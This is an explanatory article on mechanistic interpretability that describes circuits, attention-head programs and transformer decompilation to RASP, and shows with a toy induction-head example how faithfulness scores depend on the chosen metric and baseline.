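# Measuring how far a hand-built mechanistic approximation agrees with a transformer, and finding where it fails

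## What a mechanistic approximation of a transformer is

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Training sets its weights, and nobody writes down the procedure that those weights carry out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure by studying the network's internal computation. Among other things, they produce mechanistic approximations. A mechanistic approximation is a simplified account of how the trained transformer (the model), or part of it, computes its output, and it is precise enough for a computer to run.

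Because the approximation can be run, a researcher can give it the same text as the model and compare the results, though it is less clear what the comparison establishes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes behavioural interpretability, which treats the model as a black box and studies pairs of inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which characterises how the model computes those outputs. A mechanistic approximation describes the model's internals, but the easiest way to test it is to compare only outputs, and this mismatch causes much of the difficulty in measuring agreement.

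### The parts of a transformer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often around 50,000 of them. At each position it predicts the next token. An embedding matrix, E, first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the opening value of the residual stream at that position. Every later component reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the final stream is a plain sum:

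final stream = embedding + attention outputs of all layers + MLP outputs of all layers

Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that a head's work splits into two halves that one can study apart: where it looks, and what it copies from there. Write xᵢ for the stream at position i. The head multiplies xᵢ by a matrix Q to get a query, and multiplies the stream at each position j, up to and including i, by a matrix K to get a key. The match between query and key gives a score:

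score(i, j) = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which are positive and sum to one. The head then adds this to the stream at position i:

output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ O V xⱼ

Q and K determine which tokens the head attends to (its "QK circuit"), and V and O determine what it copies from them (its "OV circuit"). Because the two are separate, one can record all the attention weights in one run of the model and hold them fixed in a second. If the model has only attention heads and no layer normalisation, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

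An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a list of numbers that is typically four times as long. It then applies a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the width of the stream. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Because of the nonlinear function, the algebra that works so well on attention heads can't be applied to MLP layers, which is why so much of the early work left them out.

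Each time a component reads the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a fixed scale and shift. We can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weights. The division makes it harder to separate the contributions of individual components, because the divisor depends on the whole stream. Changing one head's output therefore slightly changes the scale at which every later component reads all the other contributions.

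At the end an unembedding matrix, U, converts the final stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

probability of t = exp(logit of t) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

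### The 2021 framework, and why explanations should run

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic compared their aim to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They began with small transformers that had at most two layers and only attention heads, and they left layer normalisation out of the equations. They mainly worked by multiplying out the layers, which expresses the logits as a sum of terms, one for each path from an input token to an output score.

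A transformer with no layers has one path, U E, which can at best store a bigram table of which token tends to follow which. One layer of heads adds rules over three tokens, such as "if *keep* came earlier and the present token is *in*, raise the logit of *mind*". Because each head stores such rules in two separate halves, it cannot store every combination independently. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers found errors of this kind by reading the weights.

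With two layers, heads in the second can use the output of heads in the first. A previous-token head in the first layer writes, at every position, which token came just before. A head in the second layer can use that information as its key. When the current token is A, the second head's query matches the position whose preceding token was A, and the head copies the token there. Elhage and colleagues called this an induction head. Given "A B … A", it predicts B. They tested the idea on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the ordinary statistics of language don't help, and the heads still attended to the right places.

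Researchers wanted explanations they could run, as well as state, slightly before the framework appeared. In January 2021, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) worked out how the vision model InceptionV1 detects curves, then built an artificial network from scratch on the same principles. Both networks were shown synthetic curves of many radii and orientations, and their responses roughly matched, a check that a description in words would not have allowed. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) makes the same case for language models. It argues that verbal descriptions of a component can be ambiguous, but a program can replace the component to test whether the model's behaviour is preserved.

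### Ablation and replacement

This kind of testing relies mostly on two interventions. Both overwrite a component's output partway through a run and let the later components recompute using the new value.

Ablation removes the information that a component carries. The crudest way is to set the component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, perhaps because later components rely on the component's average output as a constant. Their task was to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then name one of them again as the giver of something. If John is giving a drink, the next word should be Mary. Instead of zero, they used the component's average output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Every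 sentence in the task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated. A third option is to substitute the component's output from a single other input, chosen for the purpose.

The damage from removing a component can understate what it does in an undisturbed run, because other components may compensate for the loss. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that start copying the right name only when the researchers remove the heads that normally copy it.

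Replacement substitutes the approximation's output for the component's own. A successful replacement is evidence only about the part that was replaced. Hayes and colleagues substitute a program for a head's attention weights and leave the head's own V and O matrices to do the copying. Their programs are hypotheses about where heads attend, so a successful replacement doesn't show whether anyone understands what the heads move.

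### Kinds of approximation

The most conservative kind is a circuit, made by keeping some of the model's components and connections and ablating the rest. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary-and-John task has 26 attention heads and includes 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. They left all the MLP layers in place. A circuit keeps the original weights and simplifies only by omission, so someone still has to explain what the remaining heads compute. In this circuit, their computation can be summarized as finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

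A program replaces the model's weights with instructions. Hayes and colleagues recorded the attention weights of every head in four language models, gave summaries to another language model, and had it write Python functions that predict the attention weights from the text alone. The 1,664 programs, one per head, cost about $150 in total. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead started from an exact translation into RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. If every layer normalisation can be replaced by a linear function, their method rewrites a GPT-2-style model as a program with identical outputs. That program is exponentially large, so they prune it and accept the result if it gives the model's answer on at least 90% of inputs. In small models trained on formal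 tasks, this often left a short, readable program, provided the model also handled inputs longer than those in its training. The method failed for models that did not. Where it works, the program has an advantage over most circuits, which hold only for fixed sentence templates and lengths.

A model with hand-set weights is a neural network in which every weight has a known purpose. Early in the field's history, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts wired small networks by hand to compute logical functions. *Tracr* (2023) automates this with a compiler that turns readable code into transformer weights, which gives researchers models with known mechanisms on which to test their tools. AI agents can now write the weights directly. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 set transformer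 weights in code for 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication. Training was forbidden, and all 26 runs reached 100% accuracy on examples the agent had never seen. However, these networks were built to solve tasks, not to imitate a trained model. To count as approximations of one, they would also need the kind of comparison that Cammarata and colleagues made with InceptionV1.

A learned replacement is an approximation produced by training, like the transformer itself. *Circuit Tracing* describes a "replacement model" in which a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate MLP layers, replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer language model. This approach can approximate parts of the network where hand-written rules have made little progress, but people must then interpret the replacement because no one wrote it.

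### Three questions to keep apart

We can measure whether the outputs agree by running both computations and counting the matches, but even perfect agreement doesn't show that they use the same method. Mehta and colleagues report a network that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by Euclid's method of repeated subtraction, using a block of three ReLU units applied 1,000 times. It gets a perfect score on their test of three-digit numbers, but so would a lookup table with fewer than a million entries.

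An approximation is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its outputs through the same intermediate steps as the model. People often guess wrong when they try to infer those steps from the model's inputs and outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites a small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock). The transformer had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, whereas a person might add digit by digit and carry. A program that carried digits could match the transformer's output on every sum without being mechanistically faithful to it.

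An approximation can match a model's outputs and steps without explaining anything, as a perfect copy of the model would. The unpruned programs of Huang and colleagues are close to this case. Elhage and colleagues raised the problem about their own one-layer result. The algorithm was no longer a mystery, but the table of what a single head copies had about 2.5 billion entries, and they compared their understanding to that of someone looking at a giant linear regression.

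An account can also be short and accurate but explain very little. Hayes and colleagues replaced attention heads with programs, starting with the heads the programs fitted best. In the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, the programs did no better than setting the same heads to zero until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. They suspect that the best-fitted heads mostly attend to the first token and contribute almost nothing, in which case fitting them well explains little about the model.

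Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanism to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. That seems the right standard, and meeting it is much harder than getting a high agreement score.

### A constructed example

A toy example lets readers follow these measurements by hand. Both the model and its numbers are made up for illustration.

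The model has two layers of attention heads, no MLPs and no layer normalisation. It reads a sequence of the form "A B … A", where the dots stand for unrelated tokens, and must choose B, C or D as the next token. The approximation is a hand-written program with two rules. A bigram rule scores each candidate by how often it follows A in general. A copying rule finds the earlier A and raises the score of the token after it.

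| Part of the model | What it does on "A B … A" | Counterpart in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path from embedding to unembedding | Scores B, C and D as successors of A | Bigram rule |
| Previous-token head (layer 1) | Marks B's position as "preceded by A" | None as a separate step |
| Copying head (layer 2) | Finds the mark and raises B's logit | Copying rule |
| Suppressing head (layer 2) | Finds the same mark and lowers B's logit | None |

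The copying head is an ordinary induction head. Suppressing heads also occur in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found two that attend to names just as the copying heads do but write in the opposite direction, making the attended name less likely. They speculate that such heads hedge the model's predictions, which would limit the loss when a confident copy is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (2023) presents suppression as the main role of one GPT-2 small head across the whole training distribution.

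Someone who saw only the toy model's inputs and outputs, and noticed that it favours repeated sequences, could easily write the two-rule program and stop there. The program's copying rule does in a single lookup what the model does with two heads in succession, and the program has no counterpart to the head that pushes B back down.

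## Writing an approximation that can run in the model's place

There are two ways to write an approximation that can run in a model's place. One is to watch the model's behaviour and write code that behaves similarly, which is how the two-rule program for the toy model was written. The other is to start from the weights, rewrite the whole model as a program that computes exactly the same function, then simplify the program and check how much error each simplification adds. An imitation's error is unknown until someone runs it against the model, whereas an exact rewrite starts with no error, and the researcher chooses how much to accept to make the program short enough to read.

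### An early imitation by looking up the training text

In *Beyond Self-Attention* (2024), Pather used the first approach by hand. The model was a six-layer transformer with about 10 million parameters that generates imitation Shakespeare one character at a time. Pather proposed that each layer associates a prompt with a class of similar strings in the training text and predicts the characters that tend to follow those strings.

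To test this, Pather ran ten-character prompts through the model and recorded the output of each MLP layer. For each layer, a search through the 858,923 distinct ten-character strings in the training text found those that produced a similar MLP output. Pather's code then counted the characters that came after them. A weighted sum of the six sets of counts gave the prediction. For the prompt "And only l", the search at the first layer found 94 strings, all ending in "y l", and these alone came close to the model's prediction:

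| Next character | Model | Look-up, first layer only |
|---|---|---|
| i | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| o | 0.204 | 0.250 |
| a | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| e | 0.160 | 0.139 |

Pather measured the gap with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

H(p, q) = √( ½ Σₜ (√pₜ − √qₜ)² )

Here it was 0.07. For the prompt "hing tremb", the first layer alone gave a distance of 0.63, because the look-up gave "e" the highest probability, while the model gave nearly all the probability to "l". Adding the other five layers reduced the distance to 0.02.

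The mean distance between the look-up's predictions and the model's was 0.17 over 20,000 prompts. For comparison, Pather trained the same architecture three more times from different random starting points. These retrained models differed from the original by about 0.11 on average, so the look-up was only a little further from the original than a retrained copy was. On the look-up's worst prompt the distance was 0.9994, so the two predictions hardly overlapped.

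Some of the agreement probably comes from the set-up. Pather tuned six similarity thresholds and six layer weights by hand to get the best match. The fifth layer got a weight of 6, while four of the others got 0.1 or less. The prompts also came from the training text, so the search could find the prompt itself and the character that followed it. "And only l" is one of the 94 strings. Pather acknowledged that the look-up and the transformer might compute the same result in different ways, and thought the evidence was much stronger for similar outputs than for a similar mechanism.

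Nor can the look-up replace the model, because it needs the model's own MLP outputs to search with.

### From attention weights to Python

Hayes and colleagues' programs take only the text as input. To produce one, their pipeline records a head's attention weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and keeps the largest 2.5%. It lists these as word pairs with their weights in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, and a language model writes the program from that prompt.

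Some heads are easy to approximate. In one first-layer head of GPT-2 small, nearly every token in the sample sentence attends to itself with a weight above 0.96, so a function that returns the identity matrix would be enough. Other heads seem to follow grammar, and functions for these heads can call standard libraries that label parts of speech.

The score for a program is its intersection over union (IoU) with the real attention weights. If A is the head's matrix and Â is the program's, then

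IoU = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

with both sums running over all pairs of positions. Suppose a head spreads its attention over three tokens as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program puts everything on the first. The minima sum to 0.7 and the maxima to 1.3, which gives an IoU of 0.54. The score is stricter than it looks. Each row of both matrices sums to one, so a program that places a share m of the attention correctly gets m / (2 − m). An IoU of 0.69 therefore corresponds to about 82% of the attention in the right place.

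The pipeline revises each program once. It shows the language model the real and predicted attention side by side for the sentences on which the program did best and worst, then prompts it for a new version. The pipeline keeps whichever version scores higher on sentences reserved for this comparison.

In the last step, Hayes and colleagues searched all the programs written for a model's heads to find the one that best described each head. The best program had been written for a different head for 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 small and 99.9% in TinyLlama, where only one of the 704 heads was best described by its own program.

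| Model | Heads | Mean IoU, head's own program | Mean IoU, best program (appendix) | Mean IoU, best program (main text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3B | 672 | not measured | not given | 0.79 |

The two columns for the best program should agree, but they don't. The lower figures seem more reliable because they match the improvements in fit that the paper reports from the search (0.15 and 0.39). Hayes and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to fit because each head has a narrower function. But their appendix describes the scores in Llama-3B as generally moderate compared with the confident matches in GPT-2, so the trend is uncertain. The fit was worst for the fourth model, BERT-base, which fills in missing words and attends in both directions. Most of its heads got low scores.

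Because borrowed programs can fit well, the meaning of a good fit depends on how the program was chosen. If someone wrote a program after looking at one head, and it predicts that head's attention on new sentences, it is a tested hypothesis about that head. But the best of several hundred programs may just be a generic pattern that suits many heads equally well. Hayes and colleagues found that programs attending mainly to the first token fitted a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads, and noted that many high-scoring programs are not particularly complex.

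### Running the programs inside the model

Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the models with the programs, starting with those that had the highest IoU, and measured the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. On TinyStories, the corpus from which they had derived the programs, replacing 25% of heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average, or about 0.15 nats of extra loss per token.

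Two controls help to interpret that number. In one, a language model sorted the programs into six categories, and each replaced head received a random program from the wrong category. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5–10% of heads had been replaced. The categories overlapped more than Hayes and colleagues had intended, but overlap should have made the replacements less harmful, so it doesn't explain the increase.

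Setting the same heads' outputs to zero, the other control, did far less harm than the wrong programs, presumably because a head with the wrong attention pattern adds misleading information to the residual stream, while a deleted head adds nothing. Deletion is therefore the harder control to beat. The right programs gave lower perplexity than deletion at every level tested, except for the first quarter of heads in TinyLlama.

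The results on question answering are weaker. Hayes and colleagues tested the altered models on six multiple-choice benchmarks and found no significant loss with up to 30–40% of heads replaced. They conclude that the method can almost completely capture the functional role of that many heads. However, deleting the heads worked nearly as well until about half of them were gone in GPT-2, and about a third in TinyLlama. For those two models, we can't tell from the benchmarks whether the programs capture what the heads do or the heads were unnecessary for the task. They used only 200 questions per benchmark, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is too large to detect small losses.

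The toy model shows what even a perfect attention program leaves out. A program for its copying head could be this short:

```python
def copying_head(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    for i in range(n):
        matches = [j for j in range(1, i + 1) if tokens[j - 1] == tokens[i]]
        A[i, matches[-1] if matches else 0] = 1
    return A
```

On "A B … A", the function finds the earlier A and puts all the attention on the token after it. It fits the suppressing head equally well, because the two heads differ in their V and O matrices, which the replacement doesn't change. The function also works directly from the text, whereas the model's copying head depends on information written by the previous-token head. Removing the previous-token head would therefore disable the copying head but wouldn't affect the programmed version.

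### Rewriting the whole model as a program

Huang and colleagues cover the MLPs and copying matrices as well as the attention patterns, but only in small GPT-2-style models trained on a single task. They use D-RASP, a dialect of RASP. A D-RASP program starts with two variables, *token* and *position*. At every place in the input, each variable holds a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the entry for the actual value and a 0 in the entry for every other possible value. The program builds further variables with a few operations.

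**Select** compares a variable at one position (the query, q) with a variable at another (the key, k) through a matrix M, and returns a score for each pair of positions:

s(i, j) = q(i)ᵀ M k(j)

**Aggregate** adds up one or more sets of scores, applies softmax, and uses the resulting weights to average a variable w over the current and earlier positions:

v(i) = Σⱼ softmax(s)ᵢⱼ w(j)

**Element-wise operations** apply a function to the variables at a single position, as an MLP does. At the end, **project** turns a variable into logits, and the program sums the logits from all the variables.

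The translation works because the residual stream is a sum. In GPT-2-style models, it begins as a token embedding plus a position embedding, so a first-layer head's score for a pair of positions multiplies out into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a select whose matrix is a product of the model's own weights. The head then copies token and position information, which takes two aggregates. A model with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program: four selects, two aggregates, one element-wise operation for the MLP, five projections and a final softmax.

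These matrices are easier to read than the model's weights because their rows and columns usually stand for tokens or positions instead of the unlabelled dimensions of the residual stream. The number of lines also doesn't depend on the stream's width.

The program's length depends heavily on the model's depth, because every route through the model gets its own variable. If each input to an MLP gets a separate operation, the number of variables in a model with four heads per layer grows tenfold at each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head needs a select for every pair of variables available to it. Heads in the fourth layer have 2,000 variables available, so each of the four needs four million selects. These 16 million lines make up nearly all of the 16,201,616 in the full program.

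The translation is exact only if a constant can replace the divisor at each layer normalisation. In practice, a constant only approximates the divisor, so even the "exact" route begins with an approximation. Most of the failures in Huang and colleagues' work occur at this step.

### Simplifying the program and checking the cost

To simplify a program, Huang and colleagues attach a trainable gate to each connection and adjust all the gates together to minimise

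KL(model, pruned model) + λ × (expected number of connections kept)

The first term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the pruned model's predictions are from the original's. The second is a penalty on size, weighted by λ. When a gate closes, a learned constant replaces the information that flowed through its connection. Raising λ gives shorter programs that match the original model less closely, so the researchers try many values and keep the shortest program that still passes their test.

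They prune in stages to avoid writing out all 16 million lines. They first prune connections between whole components, each of which stands for many lines of the program. Next they expand what is left into separate routes and prune those, and finally they prune individual query–key comparisons. They learn the constants for layer normalisation in the same training.

After pruning, they try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "key equals query" or "key is one position before query". This worked for 34% of selects, 30% of projections and 19% of MLP operations. The rest stay as learned tables or functions that someone has to inspect, so a line count can make a program look simpler than it is. Their sorting program has five lines, but the first contains a table with more than 20,000 entries. The table does have a clear pattern, with the highest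 scores for numbers slightly larger than the current one.

The test is match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the model give the same top answer. For tasks with longer outputs, the two must agree at every position that counted in training, so one mismatched token in a 50-token answer fails the whole input. Huang and colleagues chose their 90% threshold by common sense. Among the models that passed, average match accuracy was 93% after the first and second rounds of pruning, and 95% after the third round and after the library substitutions. Nearly all the loss in match accuracy came at the start, when they fixed the divisors and removed the first connections.

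The largest reduction was for a model that finds the most frequent character in a string, whose program shrank from 16,201,616 lines to three. The first line averages all the tokens so far, which gives the relative frequency of each character. The second uses those frequencies as logits, and the third applies softmax. The program for a one-layer model trained on the same task started at 56 lines and ended up equivalent to the three-line one.

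### A program that copies a string

Another of the models reads a string in which no token occurs twice, followed by a separator, and must write the string out again. Huang and colleagues extracted a program that, in slightly simplified notation, looks like this:

```
s1 = select(query=position, key=position, key == query - 1)
a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
s2 = select(query=token, key=a1, key == query)
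a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
prediction = softmax(project(a2) + bias)
```

The first two lines store in *a1* the token that came just before each position. The next two look for a position where *a1* equals the current token, and fetch the token there. An extra rule for the separator, left out above, makes it match the position just after the start of the input. If the string is 1 3 4 2, the program runs as follows:

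| Current token | Position the program looks for | Token it fetches | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| separator | the one after the start marker | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | the one after 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | the one after 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | the one after 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | the one after 2 | separator | end marker |

In the last row the program fetches the separator, which the projection ignores. Only the bias then affects the output, and it slightly favours the end marker, so the program stops. Copying works because each token occurs only once, so the current token is enough to find the next one.

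This is the induction mechanism again. The first two lines do what the toy model's previous-token head does, and the next two do what its copying head does. Because the decompiled program came from the weights, it keeps the intermediate step that the hand-written two-rule program leaves out.

The library versions of select and project use entries as large as 10,000, so softmax puts nearly all the weight on a single position or token. The program's answers can therefore match the model's even when its probabilities are much more extreme, and match accuracy would not measure this difference.

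### Which models decompile

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They measured match accuracy over the whole range, so a program also had to reproduce the model's mistakes on long inputs. For each task they selected the model that coped best with long inputs:

| Tasks | Model's accuracy at lengths 101–150 | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
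| Majority bit, interleaved majority, most frequent token, sorting, counting, copying without repeated tokens, the same in reverse, copying without repeated pairs | 97.9–100% | 8 of 8 |
| Copying with repeats, parity, binary addition | 0–63% | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages on which the model generalised | 97.4–100% | 9 of 14 |
| Formal languages on which it did not | 2–88% | 0 of 3 |

The pattern also appeared within tasks. A copying model saved partway through training got 99.9% on inputs of the training length but 81% on the longest inputs, and decompilation failed. The finished model got about 99% on the longest inputs, and decompilation succeeded. Huang and colleagues take this as support for an existing conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a short RASP program can solve. They regard the failed decompilations as a finding about the models, since a model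 that relies on heuristics may have no short program to extract.

That seems right for some of the failures but not all. The model for binary addition scored only 50% on inputs of the length it was trained on, so it had no working algorithm to recover. The bracket languages are harder to explain. Here the model must predict which symbols may come next in a string of nested brackets with a maximum depth. For depth 4, Huang and colleagues recovered a neat program that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets and allows the string to end only when they are equal. Depths 2 and 12 gave variants of the same algorithm. The depth-3 model generalised perfectly, but the method failed on it at the layer-normalisation step. That model may well count brackets too, in a way that depends on the divisor, but the method can't show whether it does.

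The failures might also occur because the models behave erratically on long inputs, which no short program could reproduce. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six models that were nearly perfect on inputs up to length 50 and poor on longer ones, and required the programs to match them only up to that length. The method could then decompile three of them. For the other three, match accuracy stayed near zero once layer normalisation used constant divisors, so even their correct answers depended on something the method could not express.

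The link between generalising and decompiling was weaker when models were retrained from ten random starting points per task. For copying without repeated pairs, all ten models generalised but only seven decompiled. For interleaved majority, none generalised, yet two decompiled. The programs were fairly consistent. On the most-frequent-token task, pruning the ten models left seven different circuits, but all ten models reduced to the same program because D-RASP doesn't record which head or layer performs each operation.

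Huang and colleagues have not applied the method to language models. They think a simple program is unlikely to express a whole language model, because the training data are so varied. But they consider it plausible that language models contain small programs for particular tasks, since induction heads in real models resemble the copying program above.

In the toy model, the exact translation would include the suppressing head, with a matrix of negative entries that lowers B's logit. Whether pruning removed the head would depend on λ. If the head only made the model less confident in B, and rarely changed which token had the highest logit, a program without it would still pass the 90% test.

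## Choosing a measure of agreement and a baseline

Huang and colleagues' 90% test uses match accuracy, which compares only top answers. Other measures compare probabilities or losses, and they can give very different verdicts on the same program. The toy model shows how different. Suppose that on one input "A B … A", where B is the right answer, the model and the two-rule program give these outputs:

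| Candidate | Model's logit | Program's logit | Model's probability | Program's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Both rank B first, but the program gives it a lower probability. The gap of one logit is a net figure, because the program has no suppressing head, and that omission alone would make its probability for B too high. If the program's bigram scores are right, its copying rule must therefore fall short of the model's copying head by more than one logit.

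### Four verdicts on one program

The program and the transformer have the same top answer on this input, so match accuracy is 1. It would still be 1 if the program's logits were 0.1, 0 and 0.

The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of one chosen wrong answer. For B and C it is 2 in the model and 1 in the program, so the program's difference is 50% of the model's. B is therefore 7.4 times as likely as C in the model and 2.7 times as likely in the program. The measure covers only the two chosen tokens, so on the Mary-and-John task a circuit could preserve the difference between the names and still give "the" a higher logit than either.

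KL divergence compares the whole distributions. With p for the model's probabilities and q for the approximation's,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₜ pₜ log(pₜ / qₜ)

The terms for B, C and D are 0.20, −0.09 and −0.03, which add up to about 0.08 nats. KL divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. It isn't symmetric, and measured from the program to the model it would be 0.10 nats. Researchers usually measure from the model to the approximation, so the heaviest penalties fall on tokens to which the model assigns high probability and the approximation assigns low probability. KL divergence has no upper limit, which makes it hard to say whether 0.08 is good.

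Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. It is 0.17 nats for the model and 0.41 for the program. Loss recovered puts the difference on a scale:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − approximation's loss) / (baseline loss − model's loss)

A uniform guess among three tokens has a loss of log 3, or 1.10, so the program recovers (1.10 − 0.41) / (1.10 − 0.17), about 74%.

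So the program agrees with the model completely, half-way, to within 0.08 nats, or by about three quarters, depending on the measure.

### What the measures miss

Loss depends only on the probability of the correct next token, so an approximation can match the model's loss even when their predictions for other tokens differ. For example, an approximation that gives B the same probability as the model but swaps the probabilities of C and D recovers 100% of the loss. Its KL divergence from the model is still 0.07 nats, almost as large as the program's.

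The two measures are closely related. KL is the extra loss the approximation would have on average if the right answers were drawn from the model's own predictions. When B is right, the program's loss is 0.24 nats higher than the model's. When C or D is right, its loss is 0.76 nats lower, because it gave B less probability. Averaging these differences, weighted by the model's probabilities, again gives 0.08 nats.

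Causal Scrubbing, which introduces a stricter test that swaps activations between inputs, favours comparing average losses over comparing full distributions. It argues that some of a model's behaviour is noise, which an explanation would also have to account for if full distributions were compared. Even an untrained network would then need a detailed explanation of why it does nothing interesting. This is a good reason to use loss when the question is why a model performs well, but a poor one when the approximation is supposed to reproduce the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

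Averaging over inputs can also hide errors. If the model's logit for B is 2 higher than its logit for C on each of two inputs, and an approximation's is 4 higher on one and equal on the other, the approximation's average logit difference is exactly right even though it is wrong on both inputs. Average loss can hide errors in the same way. Average KL can't, because KL is never negative, so an error on one input can't offset an error on another.

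Most circuit studies now put their scores on a common scale, often called normalised faithfulness:

f = (m(approximation) − m(baseline)) / (m(model) − m(baseline))

Here m is any score, usually the logit difference. The baseline is usually the model with every component ablated, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). A result of 0 means the approximation does no better than the baseline on m, and 1 means it equals the model. Loss recovered is the same formula with loss as m. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) applies the idea to KL, with f = 1 − KL / KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence after cutting every connection. If cutting everything in the toy model left a uniform guess, KL_cut would be 0.57 and the program would score 86% on KL, compared with 74% on loss and 50% on logit difference using the same baseline. A figure such as "86% faithful" is therefore hard to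 interpret without knowing the measure and baseline.

These percentages can exceed 100% or fall below zero, so they are not shares of a whole. If the program's logit for B were 4, it would recover 111% of the loss and 150% of the logit difference, because it would be more confident in the right answer than the model is. An otherwise accurate program that left out the suppressing head would do this. If the program's logits were 0, 1 and 0, so that it preferred C, loss recovered would be −49%. The causal scrubbing write-up describes loss recovered as an aid for comparing losses that means little as a fraction, with values nearer to 100% indicating closer agreement. A score of 111% therefore reflects an error in the program, though it is easy to mistake for success.

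### The baseline sets the scale

The program's loss exceeds the model's by 0.24 nats whatever the baseline. Loss recovered is one minus that gap divided by the distance from the baseline to the model, so a worse baseline gives a better score:

| Baseline | Its loss when B is right | Loss recovered by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 1.10 | 74% |
| The model's prediction with shuffled labels | 1.84 | 86% |
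| Every component set to its value on "A C … A" | 2.17 | 88% |

Shuffling the labels pairs each prediction with the right answer to some other input. If B, C and D are right equally often, the average loss is (0.17 + 2.17 + 3.17) / 3, or 1.84. This is worse than a uniform guess because the model is confident and, after the shuffle, often wrong. Causal scrubbing uses this baseline because the goal is to explain why the model makes the guesses it does. Someone with no explanation could only propose that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs, and that proposal scores 0%.

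The last row assumes that on "A C … A" the model swaps its logits for B and C. Setting every component to its value on that input then makes the logit for C exceed the logit for B by 2. This baseline also raises the normalised logit difference from 50% to (1 + 2) / (2 + 2), or 75%.

The effect is much larger with a real vocabulary. A uniform guess among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats. If the model's loss is 3 nats per token and the approximation's is 3.24, the approximation recovers 97% of the model's improvement over the uniform guess, but its perplexity is 27% higher than the model's. The gap in nats should always appear beside the percentage.

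A baseline can also ablate components that the circuit's run leaves intact. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) scores a circuit of MLP neurons against a baseline with all attention heads and MLP neurons ablated, but the circuit's run keeps every attention head and all MLP neurons before layer 16. Even an empty circuit would probably score above zero, because those components contribute to the score. Treating them the same way in both runs would avoid this.

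Another option is to compare a circuit with a random set of components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, remove a circuit from the model and measure the fall in accuracy. They then do the same with a random set of components from outside the circuit, matched for the number of attention heads and MLP layers. To measure how much the task depends on the circuit, they divide the difference between the two accuracies by the intact model's accuracy. The control matters because removing almost any large set of components lowers accuracy to some extent.

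### What stands in for the parts left out

Unlike the two-rule program, a circuit runs inside the full model, so we have to choose what the components outside it output. Besides zeros and averages, researchers have used the component's value on a random other input (resampling) or on a counterfactual input, which is a matched sentence with the crucial detail changed.

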